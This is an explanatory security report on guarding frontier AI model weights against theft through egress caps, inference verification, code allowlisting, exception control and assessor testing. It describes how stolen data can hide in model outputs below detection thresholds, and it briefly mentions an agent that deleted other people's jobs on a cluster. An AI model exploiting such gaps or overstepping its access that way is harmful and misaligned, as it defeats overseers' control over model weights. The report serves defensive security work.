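Anthropic is the clearest public example of a company using this approach. In May 2025 it announced "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls, which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold its model weights. Anthropic described most of its other new security measures as established good practice but called this one more experimental.

The controls were not yet strict enough to prevent a theft by themselves. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. In the meantime, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why as part of this work, which also helped it detect intrusions. Any company that introduces a limit will need to do the same, because it can't choose a sensible one without knowing its normal traffic.

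In February 2026, Anthropic said that the controls make the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect, but it didn't say they make theft impossible. According to ai.rud.is, the controls were also in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, possibly with a redacted caveat. Anthropic hasn't published the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long it would take to steal its models' weights.

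Anthropic also sees the controls as a step towards networks with no outside connection. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments in the near future.

The October update also reports a prototype for inference verification, which checks that a server's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This complements a cap, because it makes stolen data harder to hide in a server's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends using both, along with a rule that every message leaving the server must answer an incoming request.

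### What researchers need to take out

Most research results are small, but some of the files that researchers routinely copy are enormous. The sizes below are illustrative:

| Output | Size | Time at 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 averages from an interpretability experiment | 1 KB | 9 seconds |
| A plot saved as an image | 100 KB | 15 minutes |
| A training log with ten values for each of 100,000 steps | 4 MB | 10 hours |
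| Raw activations (a model's internal values) for 400 prompts, one token each | 800 MB | 83 days |
| A full checkpoint of a 1 TB model | 1 TB | 285 years |

The cap effectively blocks the last two. Checkpoints and the programs that analyse raw activations have to stay inside the protected environment. If the company needs to move a full copy of the weights, for example to a new data centre, RAND requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each transfer.

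The cap doesn't block the first two, and it only delays the log. Researchers can avoid most of the delay by sending less. Someone who needs a chart can send out its 200 numbers, about 2 KB instead of 100 KB, and draw it on their own machine. A training log can report every hundredth step. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest removing a model's reasoning text from its answers before they leave.

Researchers can also use up the allowance by accident. A progress bar that sends 100 characters ten times a second would produce 3.6 MB an hour, nine times the cap. RAND expects companies to need new tools to prevent this. A simple tool would save all output inside the environment, show the researcher the size of each file and send only the files they choose.

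The cap hinders exploratory work most, because researchers often don't know which numbers they need until they have looked at many others. Those who need to browse raw activations freely may be better off working on an isolated network.

### What a cap doesn't stop

**Sabotage** doesn't require any data to leave. Hostile code could delete a checkpoint, alter the weights or falsify safety test results while staying far below the cap. The agent that deleted other people's jobs on Anthropic's cluster would have done the same damage under a cap. To reduce this risk, a company can give the code a read-only copy of the weights and separately check anything the code changes before it goes into a released model.

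**Small secrets** fit under any practical cap. With an hourly cap of 400 KB, an intruder could still take out a novel's worth of text every hour. RAND's later study of algorithmic insights notes that such insights can leak through conversations or a visible screen, where no network limit applies. Passwords and encryption keys are even smaller, so they shouldn't be on the server at all.

Inference verification doesn't fully solve this either. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a method that looks for hidden data in a model's answers. Within 250 responses, the method failed to detect some attacks that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 67 trillion tokens to steal a 4-bit copy of a 1 TB model, but only about 8,500 to steal a 256-bit encryption key.

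**Imitation**, or training a copy on the model's outputs, is another way around the cap. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful imitation attack, if they also make the thief's model noticeably better at high-risk tasks. At 400 KB an hour, a thief could take out 10,000 transcripts of 20 KB each in about three weeks. The copy would probably be worse than the original, but the company still needs to monitor what data leaves as well as how much.

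**Small models** may also be dangerous. A 4-bit copy of a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 GB. Copying it out at 400 KB an hour would take 14 months, but the 50 accounts with 1 GB quotas could take it out in less than three days. RAND warns that output limits may become unworkable if much smaller models gain capabilities that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Thiergart and colleagues also require other controls when a model isn't much larger than the data that has to leave. For such a model, a company should use a narrow interface or an isolated network, even if the model is cheap to train and researchers are used to copying it freely.

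## Introducing enforcement and testing whether it holds

It is safer to start in audit mode, in which a policy records what it would have blocked but lets it run. A company that turned on script rules, signing and output limits all at once would stop much of its own research, and staff would ask for exceptions faster than anyone could check them.

### From audit mode to enforcement

1. Run the policy in audit mode on a few machines of each kind.
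2. Sort the log into code the company needs and code it doesn't.
3. Enforce the policy on weight servers.
4. Enforce it on research clusters, starting with jobs that can read weights.
5. Enforce it on laptops.

The first machines should come from a clean image. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, warn that a list built by scanning a used machine may include malware that was already there. The audit period should cover a monthly job and a round of security updates. A product that staff have to switch off to install an update may be unsuitable.

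An audit log shows only what the control can detect. Standard Python runs a script without calling the operating-system kernel to check it, so the log for a busy research machine could be almost empty. The team should compare the log with its inventory of routes before concluding that enforcement would break nothing.

Sorting is easier by file than by event, because 40,000 entries may come from only 60 files. Each file then needs a decision:

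| What the log shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| The model server's own start-up script | Approve it and build it into the image |
| A repair script in an engineer's home folder | Review it and move it to the company's repository |
| A package installer that runs at every start | Install the packages when building the image instead |
| A script that nobody recognises | Investigate it before approving anything |

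Some products can automatically turn a whole audit log into an allowlist. That saves days of work, but it would also approve any intruder's script that ran during the audit.

Google found that audit mode can last too long. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), in *How Google Does It*, report that the company first ran Binary Authorization, its check on software before deployment, in a dry-run mode that only monitored. This revealed problems such as outdated software, but the operations team spent more time fixing issues than preventing them. Google now usually enforces the rules on new projects from the start, after monitoring briefly to check that the rules are correct.

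Lees and Chuvakin still advise newcomers to begin with monitoring. This makes sense for an old system, which has undocumented behaviour, whereas engineers can build a new system to fit the rules. An AI company should therefore enforce its policy on a new cluster from the first day and set an end date for audit mode on each old one. Google also writes policies for whole parts of the organisation, so they cover new projects automatically.

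Enforcement should start on weight servers because they hold the most valuable files and their software changes least. A company can enforce the policy on one server, wait a week and then extend it to the rest. On clusters, the rules should apply first to jobs that can read frontier weights, and may never be needed for experiments on small models.

The new script rules should reach laptops last, but if the laptops already have a binary allowlist, as Anthropic's do, it should stay on throughout. Accountants and lawyers can get the script rules before developers, since fewer of their tools are likely to break.

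### What official guidance asks for

NIST, the US standards agency, published the guide by Sedgewick and colleagues as SP 800-167 and still lists the 2015 edition as final. The guide divides the work of adopting allowlisting into five phases: planning, design, testing a prototype, gradual deployment and long-term management. NIST strongly recommends allowlisting for high-risk machines and considers it most practical where machines are centrally managed and have a consistent workload. Unlike a weight server, a research cluster fits that description poorly.

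The guide says that most products can control at least some files other than programs, such as scripts and libraries. But a footnote adds that products which can only allow or block a whole class of scripts generally do so by blocking the interpreter. With such a product, a research machine can run either all Python scripts or none. Buyers for research machines should ask whether a product can approve one Python script and refuse another.

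Australia's Essential Eight, which comes from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, is more specific. ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* sets these requirements for application control, its name for allowlisting:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Servers that face the internet | No | Yes | Yes |
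| Other servers | No | No | Yes |
| Only approved programs, libraries and scripts may run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly check of the rules, central log of allowed and blocked events | No | Yes | Yes |

This order starts with workstations, which makes sense for an ordinary office, where many attacks arrive by email. It suits an AI company less well, because the servers that hold its model weights shouldn't face the internet. The company could therefore reach level 2 without any allowlist on those servers.

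The Essential Eight mentions scripts at every maturity level, but the only interpreter it singles out is PowerShell, which must run in Constrained Language Mode at level 3 under a separate strategy, user application hardening. A cluster where researchers run new Python scripts all day can't meet the script requirement as written. The *Essential Eight Assessment Process Guide* (2023) from ACSC, ASD's cybersecurity centre, acknowledged that parts of the framework may not suit Linux machines or cloud services and told organisations to consider other guidance for them. If an AI company advertises a maturity level, customers should therefore ask which machines the assessment covered.

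Even government bodies struggle to comply. IDM's *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026) reports that 22 percent of Australian federal entities reached level 2 overall in 2025, compared with 15 percent in 2024 and 25 percent in 2023. ASD attributes the drop since 2023 to stricter level 2 requirements introduced in November of that year. These figures cover all eight strategies, so an entity with excellent application control could still have missed level 2 because of its backups.

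In October 2026 ASD launched ASD Essentials, the successor to the Essential Eight. ASD will maintain both frameworks during the transition, and organisations must keep meeting their existing obligations until regulators announce changes. According to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026), the new framework gives organisations more freedom in how they reach a security goal and rates different parts of an organisation separately. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, welcomed the shift from completing checklists to assessing whether security works, but warned that the results will depend on the assessors' skill.

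Separate ratings would suit an AI company, whose weight servers and research clusters need very different rules.

### How exceptions wear the control down

A policy can become nearly useless within a year without anyone deciding to weaken it. Suppose a team has a deadline and its scripts won't run. An administrator approves everything in a shared folder, planning to remove the rule after a week, and then forgets. Six months later, anyone who can write to that folder can run code on every machine the rule covers.

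In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, along with better measures of whether staff resolve exceptions on time. The report didn't include the number of exceptions or which controls they affected.

Someone requesting an exception to meet a deadline is a poor judge of the risk, so a member of the security team should approve each one, and a second person should approve any that affects a weight server. The request should name the code, the machines, the reason and the person who will remove the need for the exception. If AI agents can file requests, they shouldn't be able to approve them.

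Exceptions should expire automatically. Anthropic already does this for access to model weights. An employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then times out. Exceptions for unapproved code could last perhaps 24 hours for an emergency and 30 days for a research project. If a team renews an exception twice, the company should either approve the code properly or change the work so that nobody needs it.

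**Counting exceptions** is harder than it sounds, because one entry can cover a single file on one machine or a whole folder on 2,000 machines. The count should therefore include how many machines each exception affects and whether it covers fixed contents or anything placed in a location. It should also include exceptions that nobody calls by that name:

- Machines still in audit mode after the planned date.
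- Machines where a user has disabled the allowlisting software, a problem Sedgewick and colleagues describe as typical. Comparing the company's list of machines with those that report to the central log will find them.
- Trusted updaters, which are programs whose new files go onto the allowlist automatically. If pip is one, every package it installs counts as approved.

Australia's rules let an organisation make appropriate exceptions and still reach a maturity level, but it should regularly review the exceptions and any compensating controls (ASD, 2025). For example, a research cluster might compensate for allowing unapproved scripts by having no route to the weights. But under ASD's *Essential Eight assessment process guide*, assessors should not let a system owner skip a whole strategy by accepting the risk, and if even one control is ineffective, the owner can't claim the level.

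### A test plan for an assessor

The most direct test is to try to run unapproved code. The assessor writes a short, harmless marker script that records a unique number in a test log and then stops, and places a copy on each route in the inventory. The marker never touches real weights or credentials.

The marker should first run on a machine without the controls, because a faulty marker would look like a successful block. An approved script should also still run on the machine under test, because otherwise a broken server that runs nothing would pass.

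The table gives the expected results for a Windows laptop without Python, a research cluster without frontier weights, and a weight server that runs only signed code.

| Where the marker is | Laptop | Research cluster | Weight server |
|---|---|---|---|
| New program file | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Script file | PowerShell refuses or constrains it | Runs, with the file in the log | Blocked |
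| Code typed at a prompt | Runs in constrained mode | Runs, with the text in the log | No prompt |
| Notebook cell | No notebook server | Runs, with the cell in the log | No notebook server |
| Python start-up hook | No Python | Runs only in the researcher's own environment and raises an alert | Read-only folder |
| Compiled library | Blocked | Runs, with the file in the log | Blocked |
| Pickle model file | No Python | Weights-only loading refuses it | Blocked |
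| New GPU kernel | No GPU jobs | Runs | Blocked |
| Approved script with one line changed | Same as any new script | Runs without access to weights | Blocked |

Most markers should run on the research cluster, so it is more useful there to test what they can reach. Each one can try to open a dummy weight file in the protected store, contact a weight server and send a small file to an outside address. All three attempts should fail and raise an alert. On a server that allows arbitrary code under an output limit, the assessor should instead try to send out more dummy data than the limit permits.

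For every marker, the assessor records whether it ran, whether it appeared in the central log and how long somebody took to respond. The security analysts on duty shouldn't know the schedule, but a few managers should, so that nobody shuts down a training run over a drill. The first round should run on a copy of the weight server with the same image and policy.

Sedgewick and colleagues recommend repeating tests periodically, and the company should also repeat them after every major update.

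A few questions can show whether a control exists mainly on paper:

- Have you approved Python on every machine, and what may it run on each? "It's on the allowlist" answers only the first half.
- Who can write to the folders that your path rules trust?
- When did the policy last block a real job, and what happened next? If nobody can remember one, the policy may still be in audit mode.
- Can you show me an exception that expired while somebody still wanted it?

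The assessor should ask researchers as well as the security team. Researchers usually know the quickest way around a rule, and they may describe it freely if they won't get into trouble for it.

### A scorecard

Four measures cover most of what a company needs to track. The figures below are for an invented company where 4,000 jobs a quarter read frontier weights.

| Measure | 1 April | 1 July |
|---|---|---|
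| Weight-reading jobs with full provenance, past quarter | 3,600 (90%) | 3,920 (98%) |
| Open exceptions | 40 | 55 |
| Exceptions more than 30 days old | 10 | 31 |
| Age of the oldest exception | 95 days | 186 days |
| Median time from edit to run, small models | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Median time from edit to run, frontier models | 3 hours | 9 hours |
| Test markers with the expected result | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
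| Test markers detected within an hour | 18 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

In the first row, 80 jobs still read the weights without full provenance, even though the result looks like a success. Somebody should explain each of them, because one such job is enough for a thief to steal the weights. The total of 4,000 must come from the weight store's own access log. The approval system's records would leave out any job that bypassed approval, so a share calculated from them could reach 100 percent while unapproved jobs kept running.

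The number of old exceptions has tripled, and so has the wait for a frontier run. The most likely explanation is that researchers are using exceptions to avoid the queue. Stricter rules would probably make that worse, so the company should first add reviewers or approve wider ranges of settings in advance. It should also count an exception's age from its first approval, so that teams can't make an old one look new by closing and reopening it.

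The marker results need the most caution. Even if the company detected all 30 markers, the true miss rate could be up to about 10 percent from sampling error alone, at 95 percent confidence. It could be higher if an attacker uses a route that the assessor didn't think of. The one marker that gave the wrong result in July matters more than the other 29. If it was a start-up hook on a weight server, unapproved code can run beside the weights, and the company should fix that before the next frontier job starts.
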